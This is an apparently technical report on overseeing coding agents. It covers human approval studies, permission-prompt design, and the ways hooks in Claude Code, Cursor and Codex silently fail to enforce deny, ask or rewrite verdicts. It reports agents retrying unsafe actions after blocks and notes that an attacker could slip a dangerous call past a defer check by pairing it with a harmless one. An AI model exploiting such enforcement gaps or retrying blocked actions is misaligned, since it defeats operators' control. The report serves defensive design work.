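The wording of a block notice affects what the agent does next. When four small open models received a notice that the version had changed, along with a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks. When the notice gave the failed condition and its current value, they retried after 1.6%. Larger models may behave differently.

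### How many actions are waiting at once

By Little's law, the average number of deferred actions waiting equals the rate at which the system defers them multiplied by their average wait. If a system defers 30 actions an hour and each waits 20 minutes on average, then an average of 30 × ⅓ = 10 actions are waiting at any time. If each also holds up two dependent actions, an average of 30 are waiting in total.

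A deadline reduces this number by denying the actions that wait longest. How much work it prevents depends on how the waits are distributed. The table compares two patterns that both average 20 minutes. In the "steady" pattern, a held action has the same chance of getting its answer in each minute, however long it has already waited. In the "mostly quick" pattern, 90% of answers take 5 minutes and 10% take 155. The table assumes that every action answered before the deadline then runs.

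| Deadline | Steady: pending | Steady: completed per hour | Mostly quick: pending | Mostly quick: completed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 30 |
| 60 minutes | 9.5 | 28.5 | 5.3 | 27 |
| 30 minutes | 7.8 | 23.3 | 3.8 | 27 |
| 20 minutes | 6.3 | 19.0 | 3.3 | 27 |
| 10 minutes | 3.9 | 11.8 | 2.8 | 27 |

In the steady pattern, the deadline cuts the queue of pending actions and the amount of completed work by the same proportion. A 20-minute deadline, equal to the average wait, denies 11 of every 30 actions. In the mostly quick pattern, a 30-minute deadline cuts the queue by more than 60% but completed work by only 10%, because a few slow cases make up most of the queue. A team can't tell these patterns apart from the average wait alone, so it needs to know the spread of its waiting times before it sets a deadline.

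The reduction also disappears if agents resubmit every action that expires. In the steady pattern with a 20-minute deadline, 30 new actions an hour would become about 47 submissions an hour, and the number pending would return to 10. When a held action expires, the enforcement point should report to the agent which fact is still missing and refuse the same request until that fact arrives.

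## Asking a person, and when that stops working

When neither a rule nor more information can settle whether an action should run, the system can ask a person. This prevents harm only if the person reads the request and recognizes the danger. In the most directly relevant test, about six in seven people approved a clearly dangerous command.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic compared human review with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior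 the study measured.

They rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other cells of this table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
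| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

These testers would have added little as a second check on the classifier. They rejected 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's detection rate stayed level. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering the same kind of question many times, is the usual explanation, but fatigue within the session can explain only part of why testers missed so many commands, because they missed about 83% even early on. The decline may also be exaggerated, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

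With this many people, chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way, but the figure may not carry over to real work. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Knowing about the evaluation may have made some of them more careful and others more confident that nothing bad could happen. The company was also testing its own product, and it published the result to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. A reviewer who rejected every command would have scored 100%, and the company doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in the same test.

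Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. People weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

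The software developer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

### Other studies of approval

Three studies by people outside Anthropic found much higher detection rates, under conditions that made danger easier to notice.

| Study | Reviewers | Requests that should have been rejected | Share of those rejected |
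|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | one per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Wauters | players of an online game | about 34% | 66% |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs for an approval request, and the table shows the plainest one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions were "overreach", which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions from a browser game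 in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The players knew that some commands were threats.

In these three studies, at least a third of the requests deserved rejection. An agent at work may propose hundreds of harmless commands for each dangerous one, which gives a reviewer much less reason to look closely. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity caused the gap, but the share of dangerous requests in ordinary work is closer to that in Anthropic's test than to that in the game.

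The game also shows that vigilance can lead people to block safe commands. Players blocked a harmless command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

Yan's study also tested whether people protect themselves better by writing rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. When asked about actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, they approved 24 of 56. They still felt about as much in control as the other groups. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral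 compromise between "allow" and "never". The day was scripted, with no real money or data at stake, and the rule-writing group saw only the questions their own rules produced, so the study can't establish why they approved more.

Surveys give a more favorable picture. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, and even a careful reader may not recognize a dangerous command.

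### How close escalation comes to allowing

Suppose a system escalates 40 dangerous actions to people who catch 13.6% of them. They stop about 5, and the other 35 or so run. At that catch rate, escalation is much closer to allowing than to blocking, although a policy document would probably list it as one of the stricter responses.

The earlier example assumed that the milder response averts 80% of the harm, but escalation to these testers would avert 13.6%, which changes the cost comparison for milder responses. People took a median of 16 seconds to answer the plainest request in the study by Hossain and colleagues. At $60 an hour, that time costs about 27 cents.

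If a false block only makes the agent retry at a cost of 10 cents, blocking is always better than asking, because asking costs more than a false block and prevents less harm. If a false block takes $10 of an engineer's time and there are 155 harmless actions for each dangerous one, asking is the best choice when the harm would cost between about $310 and $1,750. Above that, blocking is better. This calculation leaves out the harmless actions that people reject by mistake. If reviewers stopped 76% of dangerous actions, the rate for the best design in the same study, and took 33 seconds per request, the upper limit would be about $6,000.

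Severe harm alone is therefore not a reason to escalate. The more damage an action could do, the better the reviewer has to be for asking to be safer than blocking. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is consistent with its test if the reviewer knows the system and carefully reviews a few important changes.

### Asking less often and showing more

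Fewer questions should leave more attention for each one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. A reviewer answers the first *C* requests perfectly and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. After ℓ requests, the reliability is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, which an imperfect scoring model sorted by risk. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was worn out for most of them. Escalating only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Escalating even fewer let more through, because more dangerous actions ran without review.

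No human reviewers took part, and the result follows from the model's assumptions that reviewers start out perfect and then tire. If Anthropic's testers had answered all their questions early in a session, they would have caught about 7 of 40 dangerous commands, compared with 2 after 50 prompts. A cap on questions would help, but about 33 of the dangerous commands would still run.

Claude Code's usage data suggest that human review works better on whole plans than on single actions. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, according to Anthropic. People see a plan once, before the work begins, and can judge it against what they wanted, while a single shell command may mean little to them.

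The contrast doesn't prove that people catch more danger in plans. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and Claude Code's rejection option invites them to keep planning and say what should change. A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. A proper test would plant the same dangerous step in plans for one group and in single prompts for another. Whatever the result, an agent can depart from an approved plan, so its later actions still need checks.

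Yan's results suggest that asking people fewer questions is not enough to make them catch more overreach. People who wrote their own rules answered about 11 questions, compared with 18 for those who were asked about everything, but approved a larger share of the overreach. In a third group, a model handled the routine actions and people answered 10 questions. They approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than those who were asked about everything. The sessions may have been too short for fatigue to matter, and people may trust a request more when they believe something has already screened it.

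There is better evidence for changing what the request shows. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 people 12 decisions each, with 20 people using each of four designs. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent is about to send a file containing raw invoice rows. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a request that shows only the next step gives the reviewer no reason to object.

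| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last change only added a sentence connecting facts already shown, such as a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. After statistical adjustment, that change reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. It did not help when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests both with and without the added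 sentence.

Better requests take about twice as long to read as the plainest ones, and participants rated them as more demanding. They are practical only if an organization asks rarely, which is a stronger reason to cap the number of requests than fatigue alone. The consequence statement also has to be correct. In a separate test, the software that would write it detected 89.2% of violations, so the reviewer would see no warning about the other 10.8%.

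### Questions that never reach anyone

People who tire of prompts often switch them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had created an allow rule for shell commands, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run any other command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in "bypass permissions" mode, which turns off almost all prompts.

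The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience.

The results appear in reports of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

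Auto mode limits the damage from broad allow rules by suspending them. For example, the classifier still checks Python commands even if the user has a rule that permits any Python program. Narrow rules, such as one that permits a single test command, still apply. The broad rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

In other runs, nobody is present to answer, such as when a company starts an agent every night from a script. Anthropic's documentation describes several outcomes, depending on the settings.

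| Situation in Claude Code | What happens to the action |
|---|---|
| Non-interactive run with no mode set | Denied, unless a rule, a hook or the calling program approves it |
| "Don't ask" mode | Denied, even if a rule says to ask |
| "Bypass permissions" mode | Runs, with a few exceptions such as explicit deny rules |
| Auto mode, first read of a file outside the working folders | Runs in a non-interactive run, although an interactive session would ask |
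| Auto mode, repeated blocks in a non-interactive run | Denied, and the agent keeps working |

Denying the action fails closed and usually leaves the agent free to do other work. Ending the run is safer if the agent may be under an attacker's influence, but it loses the unfinished work. Letting the action proceed fails open, which may be acceptable for reading an ordinary file. But someone who tested the agent interactively would expect it to ask first, and might not realize that the nightly run skips the question.

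### The return to manual approval

When the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and shows the user a permission prompt. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either limit.

Ordinary classifier errors rarely explain such a series; the blocks usually share a cause. At the 0.4% false-block rate measured on employees' tool calls, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to accumulate twenty false blocks, and three in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent. According to Anthropic, the usual cause is that the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure, such as which servers belong to the company. The agent may also be repeatedly trying to do something dangerous.

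The user has to tell these cases apart, and a wrong approval runs an action that the classifier has just blocked. In the August test, people approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier would have blocked. But they saw the commands as ordinary prompts with no sign of trouble. Users may read more carefully after a visible series of blocks, which the test didn't cover. A system that uses this kind of fallback should show the earlier blocked actions, and why they were blocked, alongside the new request.

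One click shouldn't be enough to permit the worst actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier never approves "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

In March, Anthropic described non-interactive runs, where nobody is there to answer, as ending when they reached a limit. Under the current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent now continues and can keep trying variants. A company that wants the run to end has to have its own calling program count the denials.

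### A procedure for asking

In the procedure for assigning verdicts, escalation to a person comes only after blocking, narrowing and deferring. Even then, an action should be escalated only if a specific person who can judge it is available in time, and if the possible harm is not so serious that blocking would be safer given how often the reviewer is likely to miss a problem.

For a long task, an agent should first ask a person about its plan, then escalate only the later actions that depart from the plan or can't be undone. Someone other than the person who started the agent can judge these requests. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that users have to pursue their own goal while overseeing the agent, and that long use of automation erodes the attention and skill that oversight needs. They recommend rotating reviewers, among other measures.

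**Show the consequence.** Hossain and colleagues propose four principles: quote the user's original restriction, show the exact action, state its combined effect in one place, and link each claim to evidence, with any gaps marked. Salerno and colleagues add that a request should make clear whether the action can be undone. For the finance manager's email, a request could contain these parts:

| Part of the request | Content |
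|---|---|
| Original instruction | Share the quarterly results with the partner |
| Exact action | Send one email to the partner's address with a 5,000-row file attached |
| Consequence | The partner would receive customers' names, addresses and phone numbers |
| Evidence | A link to the database query that produced the file |
| Still unknown | Whether the contract covers customer data |
| Can it be undone? | No |

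The software should take these details from its own records, not from the agent's description of its actions. In this example, the "still unknown" line also gives a reason to defer the action.

**A reviewer should be able to do more than say yes or no.** *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service, Bedrock Agents, in which a person can either confirm an action or take control and change its parameters. A manager could replace the customer file with totals, and the decision point would then check the new email. Salerno and colleagues also recommend separate ways to reject one action and to reject the whole approach. Without that distinction, an agent that can't email the file may try to upload it elsewhere.

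The system should cap the number of questions it asks to fit the time the reviewer really has. Ten minutes a day is enough for about 18 well-designed requests at 33 seconds each. The system should rank possible questions by expected harm and block any action whose question falls over the cap, giving a reason. If it allowed those actions instead, protection would be weakest on busy days.

When a reviewer keeps approving the same kind of action, the team can consider a narrower rule, such as one that allows emails with totals to a single partner. Yan suggests that the system propose such rules for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, so the system shouldn't create the rules automatically.

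Along with the cap, a team needs evidence that reviewers are paying attention. It can occasionally show them harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's test, and record how many they reject. If they reject few, the team should block those actions until the requests or the staffing improve.

If no one answers a request by its deadline, the system should treat it like an expired deferral, denying the action and notifying the agent. Operators should name a second person to receive urgent requests before the deadline. They should replace every "ask" rule with "deny" before starting a run with no person present, and wherever the software doesn't support an "ask" verdict. They should also limit the number of denials, after which the calling program ends the run and leaves a record for someone to read in the morning.

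## Making sure the original action does not run anyway

All of these procedures work only if the agent program carries out the verdict it receives, and often it doesn't. A program that can't ask a person, hold an action or change the action's arguments may run what the agent first proposed. This fallback to the original action is silent if nobody is notified.

With a silent fallback, the decision point would return a verdict to send totals in the finance manager's email, and the log would record that verdict, but the partner would receive all 5,000 customer records. Anyone who read the log would conclude that the personal data had stayed inside the company.

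Most of the public evidence is about coding agents, whose makers document their hooks and whose users report faults in open forums. The main cases involve Claude Code, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the code editor Cursor.

### Rewrites that changed nothing

In August 2026, a Cursor user tested whether a hook could change what the agent writes to a file. The hook was meant to replace the text of each new file with a marker. The user asked the agent to create a file containing a known phrase, then opened the file and found the phrase instead of the marker. In the forum thread *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*, a Cursor staff member reproduced the fault. For file writes, Cursor applied a hook's change to the file's path but dropped a change to its content. Rewrites of shell commands worked, so testing a hook only on shell commands would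 not have revealed the fault.

The staff member suggested two workarounds. A second hook can correct the file after the agent writes it, but the original text is briefly on the disk. Alternatively, the first hook can deny the write and send the agent instructions to propose it again with corrected content. This replaces narrowing with blocking and feedback, and the original text never reaches the disk.

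Hooks' changes to the instructions of subagents, which the main agent starts for part of a task, were lost in a similar way. In *`preToolUse` hook `updated_input` is silently ignored for the `Task` tool*, a user described a hook meant to add a made-up code word to a subagent's instructions. The user prevented the subagent from reading files and asked it for the code word, which it didn't know. Cursor gave no error or warning, and its staff acknowledged the gap. If a company had used such a hook to add "do not touch the production servers" to every subagent's instructions, no subagent would have received the rule.

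### Questions that nobody was asked

Cursor has also failed to ask for a person's approval when a hook required it. In *Hook ASK output not stopping agent*, a user described a hook that returned "ask" when the agent proposed a database command that could change or delete data. Before version 2.3, Cursor waited for an answer. By January 2026, it ran the command immediately, although its hook log displayed "ASK". Other users confirmed the fault in several later versions. One changed "ask" to "deny" and found that Cursor then blocked the command, so the hook was working but Cursor was not asking for approval.

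As of September 2026, Cursor's *Hooks* documentation still described "ask" as "accepted by the schema but not enforced" for the general hook that runs before every tool call. The same page lists "ask" as a valid answer from a separate hook for shell commands. But in March, a user reported that their agent had run `git push` without approval, and Cursor's staff replied that this was a known bug (*beforeShellExecution returns permission*).

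When Cursor ignores a hook's "ask" response, its own approval settings still apply. A user who has chosen to approve every command will still see a prompt. But according to *beforeShellExecution hook permissions (allow/ask) ignored*, a command on the user's allow-list runs without one, whatever the hook returns. Whether anyone reviews the command therefore depends on the user's settings, which whoever wrote the hook may not control.

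Codex handles the same verdict more openly. OpenAI's *Hooks* documentation, as of May 2026, says that if a hook returns "ask" before a tool call, Codex marks the hook as failed and continues the call. It also reports the error, which helps whoever maintains the hook. Daniel Vaughan's *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (2026) describes two additions in an August release, hooks that run in the background and hooks that call a tool on another server, neither of which adds support for "ask".

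These differences matter to anyone who reuses a policy script. Cursor can load hooks written for Claude Code, and Codex has some compatibility features for Claude Code's plugins. If a script returned "ask" for a dangerous command, Claude Code would normally prompt the user, Codex would report an error and continue, and Cursor might run the command without notifying anyone.

### A conditional deferral and two months of lost blocks

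Claude Code acts on a "defer" verdict only if the run is non-interactive and the model makes a single tool call in its turn. Otherwise, it logs a warning and ignores the verdict. When the model makes several calls at once, the deferred call goes through the normal permission process, according to Anthropic's hooks reference. That process may still block the action or ask the user, but if the user has already allowed that kind of action, it runs.

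The single-call condition is a particular problem because the model chooses how many calls to make. The same hook could hold a payment in one turn and fail to hold an identical one in the next because the agent also looked up an address. An attacker with influence over the agent could exploit this by having it propose a harmless call alongside the dangerous one.

Even a simple block can fail to take effect. Patchwork is a tool that adds rules and an audit log to coding agents. According to Patchwork's *Security Advisory*, from February 2026 until April 16 the tool logged every denial correctly, but Claude Code ran the actions anyway. The denials covered secret keys, destructive commands and cases where an error in Patchwork itself should have led to a block.

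Patchwork had returned an object with the field "allow" set to false. Claude Code expects a different field, "permissionDecision", set to "deny", inside a named object. It ignored the fields it didn't recognize and treated the answer as no decision. Patchwork's developers had tested the policy rules and the hook's output, but not whether Claude Code actually stopped. They discovered the fault when a routine log review turned up one tool call marked "denied" at 19:55:42 and "completed" at 19:55:43. Version 0.6.4 fixed the format, and the developers then confirmed that Claude Code blocked six kinds of forbidden action.

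The cases differ in who could have found out at the time.

| Case | What happened to the original action | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, rewrite of a file's content | Ran | Silent; the log showed the rewrite |
| Cursor, "ask" before a tool call | Ran, unless Cursor's own settings required approval | Silent; the log showed "ASK" |
| Codex, "ask" before a tool call | Continued | Error report |
| Claude Code, unsupported "defer" | Went through the normal permission process | Warning in a log |
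| Patchwork, "deny" | Ran | Silent; the log showed "denied" |

In the silent cases, the logs recorded what the hook returned but not what the agent program did with it. The reported fallbacks are safer only if someone reads the notice. In an unattended run, the warning may go unread until after an email has been sent and can't be recalled.

### Where the verdict gets lost

Patchwork's denials disappeared because Claude Code ignored fields it didn't recognize, and Cursor has the same weakness. In a forum thread titled *Bug*, a user had written a hook to change prompts before they reached the model, but that type of hook can only accept or block a prompt. Cursor's staff explained that its validator doesn't reject unknown fields, so the hook's output passed without an error and the change had no effect. Software often ignores unknown fields so that older versions can read messages from newer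 ones, but this is dangerous when an ignored field contains a restriction.

A hook's decision can also fail because of the text around it. Claude Code reads the decision only if the output contains nothing but a single JSON object (a standard format for structured data). If the user's shell prints a greeting first, Claude Code treats the output as plain text, so a denial has no effect and the output appears only in a debug log. A hook can avoid this by returning exit code 2 when it ends, which blocks the call even if the text is malformed. Exit code 1, the conventional code for failure, doesn't block anything by default.

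Software that translates verdicts between products can lose them too. The code of clash 0.6.2, a policy tool that supports several agents, converts "ask" into "proceed" before passing the verdict to Codex. An adapter by the developer pivanov is safer because it throws an error when it can't translate a Cursor event.

A hook that rewrites shell commands can miss some of them if a team sets it up only for Bash, Claude Code's usual shell tool. Claude Code can also start shell commands through a tool called Monitor. The hook can deny a Monitor command or send it to the user, but it can't rewrite the command unless the team also names Monitor in the hook's settings. On Windows computers without Git Bash, Claude Code uses PowerShell instead, so the hook never runs.

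**Whether a hook runs can depend on the type of session.** Cursor's cloud agents, which run on remote machines, sometimes begin with read-only turns, during which no hooks run. They also don't load hooks from a user's home folder, so a personal rule that works in the editor doesn't apply when the same user starts a cloud agent. In the forum thread *Do Antigravity IDE / 2.0 actually execute plugin hooks (PreToolUse/PostToolUse)*, a user of Google's Antigravity reported a controlled test in which hooks ran in the command-line program but not in the editor or desktop app.

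**Hooks that fail or finish late.** Claude Code and Cursor let the action go ahead by default if a hook's script crashes or its path contains a typo. Claude Code shows an error notice in the session when this happens. If a hook reaches its time limit, usually ten minutes, Claude Code passes the call to the normal permission process. It does the same if a hook starts a background process and exits before that process has decided, because Claude Code stops reading the output soon after the hook exits. Background hooks in Codex can't stop a call either, because the agent doesn't wait for them.

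Codex also skips new or changed hooks until the user reviews them, and it prints a warning at startup if any need review. This protects users from malicious hooks, but after a company edits a hook's definition, the hook doesn't run for a user until that user approves it. Hooks that an administrator manages centrally don't need approval.

**Some actions don't trigger hooks.** When a Claude Code user mentions a file with the @ sign, the program inserts its contents into the prompt without a tool call, so a hook that protects the file never runs. A rule in the permission settings that denies reading the file does cover this case. *Cursor CLI AskQuestion tool skips preToolUse and postToolUse hooks* is a user's report of a tool in Cursor's command-line program that hooks miss. OpenAI warns that Codex's hooks don't catch web searches or some shell commands, and that the agent can often do equivalent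 work through another tool. It therefore calls these hooks a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary.

### Making the restriction part of the permission

The way these products represent a rewrite makes it more likely that the original action will run anyway. A hook in Codex that rewrites a call has to return "allow" and put the new arguments in a separate field. If the software drops that field, the original call still has permission to run. It is safer to tie the permission to the new arguments, so that an enforcement point that can't make the change has no permission to act.

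Obligations in XACML already work this way. Under its basic rule, an enforcement point refuses access if it can't meet an obligation. A verdict to narrow the finance manager's email could be a permission with the obligation "replace the attachment with totals", and escalation could be a permission with the obligation "get the manager's approval first". A mail wrapper that didn't support the totals obligation would have to refuse the email.

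But the rule doesn't protect every system that uses XACML. OASIS defines three types of enforcement point (base, deny-biased and permit-biased), and the table shows how each responds.

| Answer from the decision point | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, with an obligation it can meet | grant | grant | grant |
| Permit, with an obligation it can't meet | refuse | refuse | grant |
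| Deny, with an obligation it can't meet | no clear rule | refuse | grant |
| No applicable policy, or an error | undefined | refuse | grant |

Under the standard, a permit-biased enforcement point can grant access even when the policy denies it. Suppose a policy denies the email and also requires a message to the security team. If the messaging system is down, the enforcement point can't meet that obligation, so it allows the email. A company that relies on obligations to narrow or escalate actions therefore needs deny-biased enforcement points.

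The message format also has to preserve the distinction between obligations, which are binding, and advice, which an enforcement point may ignore. A draft of XACML 4.0 from OASIS combines the two into a single "notice" and marks the difference with one attribute. A program that failed to read that attribute could treat an obligation as advice.

AADP applies the same principle more broadly. An enforcement point that refuses an action because of an unknown obligation must also report "not_attempted" and name the obligation. Saha explains that a policy author must be able to assume that the enforcement point either honored an obligation or visibly refused the action.

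Software that follows the protocol must ignore unknown fields, as Cursor and Claude Code do, but it must refuse the action if it doesn't recognize an obligation or verdict. If a later version of the protocol added a "narrow" verdict, an older enforcement point would therefore refuse the action instead of running the original. If a designer added the same restriction as an ordinary field, the older enforcement point would ignore it and could run the original action.

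Saha also describes a minimal enforcement point that supports only "permit" and "deny". It treats "propose", which asks for a person's approval, and "dry_run", which asks for a rehearsal, as refusals to act. Many existing products could easily do the same. If Cursor treated "ask" as a refusal before every tool call, it would block too many actions, but no action would run without the approval that a hook had requested. Cursor already treats "ask" as "deny" when a hook returns it before a subagent starts. Codex is similarly inconsistent. It continues the call if a hook returns "ask" before a tool runs, but some unsupported fields in its approval hook fail closed.

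These rules work only if the enforcement point follows them. Saha's protocol doesn't defend against an enforcement point that submits one action and performs another, and no message from the decision point could prevent that. If a product ignores "ask", the team using it has to return a verdict that the product does enforce, because better wording in the verdict won't solve the problem.

### When the check itself breaks

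If a check crashes or cannot be reached, the enforcement point has no verdict, so its designers have to decide in advance whether to let the action run (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

There are good reasons to fail open. Many hooks only format code or send usage statistics, and it would make little sense to stop the agent because a formatter crashed. Failing closed can also cause harm. If an agent restarts failed servers and the policy service runs on one of them, failing closed can stop the agent from fixing the outage. A broken hook that covers every tool may even prevent the agent from repairing it. For a similar reason, Anthropic's setting for failing closed has no effect on hooks that run when Claude is about to finish, because a block there would send Claude back to work on a fault it can't repair.

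Failing closed is usually better for a security check that fails at random. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous and the hook crashes on one call in 1,000. If the system fails closed, it blocks about 10 actions, nearly all of them harmless. If it fails open, those 10 actions run unchecked, and on average 0.05 of them are dangerous. Failing closed is better if letting a dangerous action run is more than about 199 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If blocking a harmless action costs 10 cents for one retry, failing closed is better when a dangerous action would cost more than about $20.

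Lasting failures are a stronger reason to fail closed. If someone mistypes the path to a hook, a system that fails closed blocks every call the hook covers, and users complain within minutes. If the system fails open, all 50 dangerous actions go unchecked and work continues as usual, so the fault may last for months. Failing open also lets an attacker get past the check if they can crash it or make it time out.

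In Claude Code 2.1.295 and later, a team can set "onFailure" to "block" on individual hooks that run a command or contact a web service. The action then doesn't run if the hook can't start, crashes, takes too long or returns invalid data. The setting doesn't work for hooks that run in the background. Hooks written as functions through Anthropic's Agent SDK already block a tool call if they reach their time limit.

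On Windows without Git Bash, some failing Claude Code hooks block the call even if "onFailure" is not set, but once someone installs Git for Windows, the same failures let the call through. Setting "onFailure" explicitly prevents this. Cursor has a similar option, "failClosed", which is off by default.

Neither setting fixes an unsupported verdict. If a hook in Cursor returns "ask" in the correct format, the hook has worked, so "failClosed" doesn't apply. Similarly, Claude Code doesn't count plain text from a script as a failure, so the greeting that hides a denial would still let the call through even with "onFailure" set to "block".

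AADP offers three choices for when the enforcement point can't reach the decision point, and requires the operator to choose one explicitly:

- "fail_closed" performs no governed action. Saha recommends this.
- "fail_static" permits only actions on a stored list and queues a record of them for later delivery.
- "fail_open" performs the action. It must not be the default.

The stored list may include actions that only read, or that the system can reverse, provided their approval doesn't depend on information that changes. It can't include anything that needs a budget, a person's approval or an obligation. During an outage, the finance manager's agent could still read last quarter's report, but it couldn't email the partner. This keeps some work going without giving up the checks on serious actions, but someone has to keep the list up to date because an action that was safe when the list was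 made may no longer be safe.

Systems also need a rule for hooks that return nothing. In Claude Code, the decision then falls to the normal permission process. In the Copilot SDK, a toolkit for building on GitHub's coding agent, the tool is allowed to run, according to GitHub's *Pre-tool use hook*. In ragnoroct's thread *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks*, a user wrote that Cursor also treats an empty answer as "allow" and warned that this could let dangerous commands run. A security hook should therefore always return an explicit decision.

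### A procedure for preventing fallbacks

It helps to list what each program supports by verdict, tool and kind of session, because support varies with all three. The table is based on documentation from November 2026 for Claude Code, September for Cursor and May for Codex, along with the Cursor forum reports.

| Program, tool and session | Block | Narrow | Escalate | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
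| Claude Code, shell and file tools, interactive | yes | yes, but auto mode may deny the changed call | yes | no; logs a warning |
| Claude Code, shell and file tools, non-interactive | yes | yes, with the same exception | blocks unless another hook or the calling program answers | only with one call in the turn |
| Claude Code, Monitor commands, hook set up for Bash only | yes | no | yes, if the session can ask | test first |
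| Claude Code, files mentioned with @ | no hook runs | no hook runs | no hook runs | no hook runs |
| Cursor, shell commands, editor | yes | yes | no | not offered |
| Cursor, file writes, editor | yes | path only | no | not offered |
| Cursor, starting a subagent, editor | yes | no, as of February | blocks, if the subagent hook returns it | not offered |
| Cursor, cloud agent, read-only turns | no hook runs | no hook runs | no hook runs | no hook runs |
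| Codex, simple shell commands, file edits and MCP tools | yes | yes, if returned with "allow" | no; reports an error | not offered |
| Codex, other shell commands | unreliable | unreliable | no | not offered |
| Codex, web searches | no hook runs | no hook runs | no hook runs | not offered |

A team should test the Codex rows in each kind of session it uses, and add rows for its own tools and exceptions for particular calls. For example, in Claude Code's auto mode, a subagent delivers its report through a special tool. If a hook returns "ask" for that call, no prompt appears and the report goes through, so the hook has to return "deny" to stop it.

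**Write down a fallback for every verdict.** The hook, or the software that translates verdicts for it, should look up the current program, tool and session in the table. If the verdict isn't supported there, the hook should return a supported one from a list like this:

| Intended verdict | Fallback if the program can't carry it out |
|---|---|
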